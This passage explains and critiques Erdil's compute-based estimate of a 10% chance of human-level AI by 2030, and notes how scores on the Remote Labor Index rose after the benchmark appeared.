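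To estimate when researchers might find algorithms like the brain's, Erdil also treated the search as a matter of computing power. Evolution found the brain's algorithms with at most about 10⁴⁵ operations, and AI developers had so far used perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ in total. He assumed that success was equally likely at each further tenfold increase. There are 15 such steps from 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵, and he expected developers to take three of them by 2030, which gives a chance of 3/15, or 20%. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thought the true chance should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing power.

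The calculation is weak because nobody knows whether each tenfold step is equally likely to succeed, and because the result depends on the upper limit. If the limit were 10⁴⁰ instead of 10⁴⁵, the same reasoning would give 30% before halving. The thousandfold growth in computing power by 2030 is also extrapolated from a trend. Like biological anchors, the calculation is a causal argument that needs a trend to produce a date.

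Events so far support Erdil's criticism of extrapolation more clearly than his 10% estimate. In March 2025 he noted that no good benchmark for remote work existed, and that if one did, current systems would score so badly that a straight-line extrapolation might put success decades away. The Remote Labor Index appeared seven months later. Its first scores were very low, and forecasters had no earlier scores to extrapolate from, but the best score rose quickly over the next year.
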